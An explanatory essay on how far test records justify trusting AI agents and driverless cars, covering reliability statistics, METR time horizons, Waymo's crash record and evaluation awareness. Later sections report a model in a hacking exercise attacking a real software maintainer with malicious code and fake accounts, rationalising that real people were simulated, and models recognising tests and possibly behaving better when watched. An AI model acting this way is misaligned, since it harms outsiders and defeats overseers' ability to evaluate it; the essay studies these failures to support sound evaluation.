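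The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% with four attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. The best models could therefore answer practically every question, but not consistently. Among weaker models, the strictest score was as much as 80 percentage points below the most lenient one.

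Some drop is unavoidable, because a model with an independent 97% chance on each try will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The results also overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. But the models only had to answer single questions, and an agent that has to look up an order, read a policy and send a payment has more chances to go wrong.

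Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A shop whose agent assesses broken goods from customers' photographs should probably test that ability separately.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The evaluator METR measures how difficult a task can become before an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is defined the same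 way. The 80% horizon is shorter because agents do worse on longer tasks.

A 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, that pattern would give a consistency of at least 0.67, because two thirds of the tasks score 1. GPT-5 was therefore much more consistent than an agent with an even chance of success on every task, but on the remaining third a user could not predict whether it would succeed.

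Recent horizons are much longer and much less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks, that METR has often had to guess how long those take people, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success.

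The figures also depend on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

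*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer measurements that METR published in November 2026. The new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

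Agents may also do worse on real work than on test tasks of the same length. Naam looked at figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the difference between real work and tests arises because METR times its test tasks using skilled people who are new to the project, while an expert who already knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, because it designs them to be self-contained, with a result that a program can check. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

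METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. A few broken tasks would also ruin the result, since even a perfect agent could not score above 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured them. An 80% success rate may be good enough for a programmer who reads what the agent has written before using it. At that rate, a shop that lets an agent send payments alone would lose money on one request in five, so it needs to know the agent's horizon at a higher success rate, which METR has not measured.

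## How much does a record of success prove?

Suppose a shop wants to let its agent issue refunds unsupervised, so it first has clerks check 3,000 refunds in a row, and they find no mistakes. The agent may still make mistakes. If it got one refund in 10,000 wrong, it would have about a 74% chance of producing the same clean record. The shop can, however, work out how high the error rate would have to be to make such a record surprising.

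### The 3/n bound

If an agent gets each refund wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting *n* refunds right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 3,000 correct refunds in a row is practically zero. At 0.1% it is about 5%. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% *confidence bound*, meaning that an agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 3,000 right.

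To find the bound for any number of trials, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), so *pn* must be about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Mistakes raise the bound. If the clerks had found one error in the 3,000 refunds, the bound would be about 0.16%, and with ten errors it would be about 0.57%. Colin's auditor found ten mistakes in 500 requests, which gives a bound of about 3.4%. Colin thinks the agent is right 98% of the time, but it could be right less than 97% of the time.

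The 95% describes how often a worse agent would fail the test, though people often take it to be the probability that the agent is good. To get that probability, a manager has to say what she believed about the error rate before the test. If she first treated every error rate as equally likely, 3,000 refunds without an error would leave her about 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

The record is much weaker evidence about any one kind of request. If 3% of the requests are disputed, the clerks checked only 90 disputed ones, and 90 correct decisions give an upper bound of 3.3% on the agent's error rate for disputed requests. The record is also reliable only if the clerks check every refund, because customers who receive too much money usually don't complain. A shop that counts only complaints could have a clean record on overpayments with a very bad agent.

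### The chance of doing as well again

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is one half, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

Their derivation starts with a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). Since nobody knows λ, Littlewood and Strigini give every possible value the same weight and add up the chances. The total for the *t*₀ hours already completed is 1/*t*₀, and the total for those hours plus another *t* is 1/(*t*₀ + *t*). Dividing the second total by the first gives the chance of surviving another *t* hours after surviving *t*₀:

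*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance of no failure is one half. It stays at or above 95% only for a period one nineteenth as long as the record, which is about 53 hours for this program. After 3,000 refunds without a mistake, the shop has an even chance of at least one mistake in the next 3,000 and a 95% chance of none in the next 158.

This is consistent with the 3/*n* bound, under which the shop was 95% sure that the error rate was below 0.1%. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would make about three mistakes in its next 3,000 refunds, so the shop can be fairly sure that mistakes are rare and still expect one soon.

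Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every failure rate the same weight is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was built. They therefore also consider a program that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but that engineers can test for only 1,000 hours. In one example, an observer who puts the chance at 50% after a failure-free test must have already put it at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

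### One failure in a billion hours

By the 3/*n* bound, engineers would have to watch a system run for three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets the aviation target of one such failure in a billion hours. That would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would take about 1.1 million years to see a single failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

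Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli use data from a program that at first failed on 98% of inputs, and on fewer than 0.1% after programmers removed a handful of bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and fixing each one brings a smaller improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

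Such reliability may be possible, but nobody can establish it by testing before the system goes into use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation regulators dealt with this by judging how the software was developed instead of setting a failure rate for it. British guidance for nuclear power limited the reliability that could be claimed for safety software to one failure in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants had to have other protection as well.

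A refund agent is a much easier case because it can be allowed to fail more than once in a billion hours, and engineers can test it faster than customers write to it. Butler and Finelli calculate that the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A shop could run its agent on 30,000 old requests in a weekend, and if the agent made no mistakes, the test would put an upper bound of 0.01% on its failure rate. But someone would have to know the right answer to every request, and the old requests would have to resemble the new ones.

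### What prior knowledge adds

People who build or buy a system usually know something about it before they test it. A standard Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, but it needs a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Almost nobody can justify one in such detail. The lack of justification matters little when the record contains many failures, but when it contains few or none, the conclusion may depend mostly on details that someone made up.

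Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend. For example, she might be 90% confident, before any testing, that the agent's error rate is no higher than 0.01%. Many priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make, such as that the error rate is below 0.1%.

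The worst prior is the one under which a clean record counts for least. It puts the whole 90% at an error rate of exactly 0.01%, the highest rate her belief allows, because a clean record would be stronger evidence for an agent with a lower rate. It puts the other 10% just above 0.1%, where an agent barely violates the claim and is hard to tell from a good one. An agent with an error rate of 5% would be easier to detect, since it would probably make a mistake within the first hundred refunds.

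A manager who is 90% confident that a refund agent is good starts with odds of 9 to 1, and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. Each refund handled without a mistake multiplies the odds by about 1.0009, since a bad agent is 0.09 percentage points more likely to make a mistake than a good one. She therefore needs about 830 clean refunds, compared with 3,000 under the 3/*n* bound. If she is only 10% confident to begin with, the odds start at 1 to 9, and she needs about 5,700.

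She can't justify claiming an error rate below 0.01%, however many refunds the agent handles without error, because she has given no reason to believe that the agent is better than that.

So much depends on the starting belief that it needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety mechanisms that work separately from the machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. The shop's $50 limit is an example, since engineers can read and test the payment software that enforces it before the agent sends its first payment.

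A supplier who wants approval has an incentive to set the starting figure at 90% rather than 10%, and the method does not correct an inflated figure. The method's advantage is that an objector can see the figure and dispute it.

### The driverless car record

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI system with authority to act in dangerous surroundings. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Using the same 3/*n* bound, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

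Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

Conservative Bayesian inference can raise or lower the requirement of 275 million miles, depending on how confident the assessor is at the start. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that it has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

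A single death greatly increases the mileage the confident assessor needs. With one death on the record, she would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, while someone who treated every rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. Under the worst prior in this case, a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

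Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven nearly as far as RAND's figure. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
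|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Waymo's rate is based on 183 injury crashes, so its statistical uncertainty is only about 15% either way, far too little to account for the difference from human drivers. The human rate is less certain, because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that the police don't hear about 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human figure to match. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is 82% lower than the human rate, with no correction for unreported crashes.

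Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but others have found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analysed 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure depends on judgement, since the researchers had to decide from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. The difference in police-reportable crashes also varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

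Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injured people much less often than the average human driver on the same city streets. That average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the record does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

Waymo's record does not show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no worse. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, and the large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

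### The freeway

The crash comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of Waymo's chief executives had said "the edge cases are different" on freeways, and that an engineering director named construction and police activity among the differences.

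According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled the fleet in June to change its software, and resumed the service in July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides throughout the country.

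Waymo said that the closure incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the two concern different roads and different events. A car that drives at speed past road workers and hits nobody adds no injuries to the record, and its extra mileage slightly lowers the crash rate. The regulator had to judge what could have happened to the workers, and the crash record contained almost no information about that.

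Similar incidents happened on city streets. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of reports of robotaxis running red lights, ignoring closures or coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called these largely isolated. They may well be rare over so many miles, and the company's low injury rate suggests that few end badly. Still, a regulator who sees only crashes misses the errors that don't cause one.

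Which success rate applies to a case is a practical question here. Someone taking a robotaxi across San Francisco can reasonably rely on the record of 271 million miles. The record for freeways at night, when road crews are out, is much shorter and includes repeated failures.

### When failures come together

The 3/*n* bound assumes that trials are independent, but Waymo's construction incidents were not. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars in the Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may still read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake there until somebody intervenes.

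This can make a clean record nearly worthless to the shop. Suppose the agent handles 200 refunds a day and is faultless on most days, but on one day in 500 it gets all 200 wrong, perhaps because the courier has changed the format of its records. Its long-run error rate is 0.2%, yet it has about a 48% chance of going a year without a mistake. A manager who then applied the 3/*n* bound to 73,000 clean refunds would conclude that the error rate is below 0.004%, about 50 times too low. Because the errors come a whole day at a time, the bound should be applied to the 365 days, and it then supports only the claim that fewer than one day in 120 is bad.

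Similar requests reduce the value of a record in the same way. If 2,400 of the 3,000 refunds followed a single warehouse fire, the agent in effect made one decision 2,400 times, and the other 600 refunds give a bound of about 0.5% on its failure rate. Repeated runs can also mislead. If a developer ran 100 easy requests 30 times each, the steady agent, which gives the same answer every time, would earn 3,000 successes that are no better evidence than 100.

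Zhao and colleagues accept that failures on real roads are only approximately independent, and leave the effect of related failures to later work. An assessor can roughly correct for them by counting days, couriers or kinds of claim instead of individual refunds, though this requires some idea of what would make the agent fail repeatedly.

A second agent that checks the first adds less reliability than it seems to. If each misses 1% of bad claims independently, the pair should miss only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to do the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Similarly, a torn receipt that confuses one agent will probably confuse the other.

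### When the supplier updates the model

All the calculations so far assume that the system stays the same, but companies change their AI systems often. Waymo's 271 million miles include driving by every software release it has used. Waymo points out that dividing the miles by release would weaken each comparison, that recent miles outnumber old ones, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature. Combining the releases is reasonable for finding out whether Waymo's cars have reduced injuries, but the total is a weaker basis for trusting newly installed software.

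Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to the harm a bad software fix can do, and that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without trouble. Zhao and colleagues add that a steady fall in failures does not guarantee that the latest update is sound, because the trend describes the average update.

Even a fix aimed at a known fault may not remove it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, states that all the affected cars had received the new software. By November 2026 the regulator was investigating whether the update had worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation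 had happened after the update. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November construction incidents also came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. The updates may not have made the cars worse, but nobody should have assumed they had solved the problem.

How much an old version's record counts as evidence for a new version depends on how sure we are that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cover this case. They start with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to satisfy the confident assessor, and calculate how many more miles the new version must drive to support the same claim. The table also applies their formula to the refund agent, starting from the 830 clean refunds that a confident manager needed.

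| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2,200 |

At 80% confidence, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did. The assessor could apparently require less driving if she discarded the old record and started again, but she would then need to be 90% confident that the new version was 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation for the update assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

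An even longer record of success by the old version can lower confidence in the new one. The worst prior includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just bad enough to make the claim false. Each success by the old version makes this possibility more likely relative to the others. If assessors allow that an update may make the system worse, even an excellent old record doesn't establish anything about the new version.

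The shop can estimate its confidence in an update from the supplier's history. Littlewood and Strigini use a rule for this. If something has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five earlier updates all left the agent no worse, the chance that the sixth will too is six in seven, or about 86%. The shop would then need about 1,800 more clean refunds. Justifying 99% confidence would take 98 good updates in a row.

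The shop can test the new version more quickly by running both versions on a set of old requests, including disputed ones, whose right answers it knows. If the new version repeats the old one's successes and makes no new mistakes, the manager has better grounds for confidence than the supplier's history could give her, at least for requests of those kinds. Clerks can approve the agent's refunds, as they did at the start, until the live record has grown again.

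Updating the model leaves some parts of the system unchanged. Payment software that rejects anything over $50 will still do so, and its record still counts as evidence because nobody altered it. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in simple software outside the model, where a new version of the model cannot change them.

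## Does good behaviour in tests show how a system will behave in use?

Suppose the refund agent handles 500 test requests without a mistake. By the 3/*n* bound, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on requests like those is below 0.6%. To apply that figure to next month's customers, the shop has to assume that their requests will resemble the test requests, and that the agent handles a request in a test as it would handle the same request from a customer. If the shop tests the agent on last spring's requests, they may differ from the ones customers send next month. Even if the shop copies real requests word for word, the agent may behave differently in the test if something in it indicates that no customer is waiting.

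### When test cases differ from real ones

Tests usually differ from real use for ordinary reasons. A test built from last spring's requests may include no winter coats and no messages in Polish. The shop can recalculate the agent's overall success rate for a new mix of requests, as Colin could for disputed ones, but not for a kind of request that the test left out.

Small differences in wording can also change how a system behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The study measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. Engineers who write their test requests as questions could therefore misjudge an agent whose customers mostly send complaints.

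Engineers who assess driverless cars try to limit the mismatch between tests and use by making narrow claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor, a program that checks each movement the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. They count the monitor's decisions only within one *operational slice*, such as one version of the software at city junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A decision made just above 15 metres per second belongs to a different slice. Their results hold only until the software or the surroundings change significantly.

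Even within a slice, the record may not be detailed enough. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard, but a log may not record which. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more correct decisions an assessor needs to see after one failure before she is 95% confident again. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. If she takes into account which kind of failure it was, she needs about ten trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as if she treats all failures alike. Under the worst prior, one failure of that particular kind is strong evidence against the monitor, as a single death is on a driverless car's record. An assessor with the vaguer log may think she is being cautious and still end up far too confident. A shop that logs every mistake as "wrong refund", without separating overpayments from refusals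 of genuine claims, could make the same error.

Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who doubts that each decision is independent of the one before. As the car's record without failure grows, her confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long record may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

An intervention can also make it hard to tell what the right action was. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody can see whether the car would otherwise have crashed, and engineers have to work that out from the data. Similarly, if the agent refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the shop may never learn whether the claim was genuine.

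### When a model can recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted the text "to test if I was paying attention". The term need not imply that the model is conscious. *The Evaluation Differential* claims only that a model's behaviour can depend on whether its situation looks like a test.

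*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. It then estimated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

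These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked whether they are in one. Li and colleagues did not study whether models raise that question unprompted or act on the answer. They treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

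A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### What the 96% figure means

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits, rather than whether it can do a task.

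"Considered" is a weak word here. In an earlier study, the institute counted a model as having "considered" whether an online service was simulated if it raised the possibility at all, and as having "stated" it only if it seemed to accept it as a working premise. If the institute counted the same way in December, one doubtful sentence in a long run would be enough for that run to count. The 96% therefore shows that the idea came up in almost every run, but not that the model concluded it was in a test or that it would otherwise have acted differently.

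The figure also needs a baseline, since a model may have the same suspicion while doing real work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A customer who demands $9,000 for a lost sock would make the refund agent suspect a test even in real use, so a test with that customer would still represent real use. An account named "TEST_014" would appear only in the test, so the suspicion it causes makes the result less informative.

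There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce a model's covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing that reasoning can increase them. In its own audit, Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of the transcripts these linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic does not report how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things, but the 43% is closer to what a user needs to know.

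### The July incident

In July 2026 UK AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise, describing them as "personas".

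Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied whether better information would have stopped it. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could not reach anyone. The model did not attack less often as they added clarifications, and with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25.

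The model did much better when the researchers only asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. A test made up of such questions would have been reassuring, even though the model kept attacking. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The size of this gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a shop that asks its agent whether it may refund $400 without approval learns little about what the agent will do when it has a $400 claim and sixty open tickets.

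The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

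Suspecting a test did not always make a model hold back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an email account. These runs count as passes, but they are mainly evidence that obstacles stopped the model.

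Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

### How a bad model could pass 500 tests

If a model suspected 96% of tests and misbehaved on 10% of the tasks it did not suspect were tests, it could behave much better in tests than in use. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 or any other model behaves this way.

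The model does not suspect it is being tested in 4% of tests, and it misbehaves in 10% of those, which is 0.4% of all tests. Its chance of passing 500 tests in a row is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it never suspected a test, its chance would be 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

The last column of the table shows a manager's confidence that the model is completely sound after it passes all 500 tests, if she at first thought it equally likely to be completely sound or bad in this way.

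| Share of tests the model suspects | Chance that the bad model passes all 500 | Manager's confidence that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Practically nil | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 96% | 13% | 88% |
| 99% | 61% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the model suspects 96% of the 500 tests, clean results still raise the evaluator's confidence in it from 50% to 88%. All of that gain comes from the roughly 20 tests the model does not suspect. By the 3/*n* bound, 20 clean tests support only the claim that the model misbehaves less than 15% of the time, while 500 would seem to support a limit of 0.6%. An evaluator who knew which tests the model suspected could discard them and report the 15% limit. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, and the 20 unsuspected tests may be unusual in other ways.

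Making tests more realistic can help more than adding tests. Increasing the number of tests from 500 to 1,000 would reduce the bad model's chance of passing from 13% to about 2%. Keeping 500 tests but making them realistic enough that the model suspected only 90% of them were tests would reduce its chance to 0.7%.

Real models may not follow this pattern. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that do a lot of *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested on hacking skill might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models that scored better on the test still tended to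 do better in real use, so such a test could help a shop choose between two agents, even though it would not show how often either would ignore a warning.

### Ordinary errors

A shop might reply that its agent's failures are mostly ordinary errors, which don't depend on whether the agent suspects a test. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes first among the things people monitoring AI systems may need to detect, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the Princeton tests of airline agents. An agent that can't read a torn receipt will fail in tests as well as in real use, whatever it suspects. For errors like this, the inference from tests to use holds almost fully if the test cases closely match real ones. The main exception is that a model might work more carefully if it thinks someone is marking the result.

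Some errors are harder to classify. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions. A refund agent that had to clear its queue by Friday might similarly decide that two genuine claims were duplicates and close one. This would look like a simple mistake in the log, but it would happen more often when the queue was long, and a test that gave the agent one request at a time would miss it.

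### Replaying real sessions

Developers can make tests more realistic by using real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them from the same point. If the model is an agent that uses tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses.

The results so far are good. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with how often the model misbehaved after release. The rates of 13 kinds of behaviour had changed by more than half. Replays predicted the direction of the change correctly for 12 of them, while deliberately difficult prompts did so for seven, about the same as chance. Thirteen is a small number, but safety forecasts can rarely be checked against real use.

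Replays reduce both kinds of mismatch, since the cases come from real users and contain fewer signs of a test. They predict behaviour in use best when the system makes a single decision, such as whether to approve a claim that a customer has already made. In a longer exchange, the new agent may ask a question that the old one never asked, and the shop has no record of how the customer would have answered. OpenAI also warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. Replayed requests also leave out any tricks that customers invent later.

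### Monitoring real use

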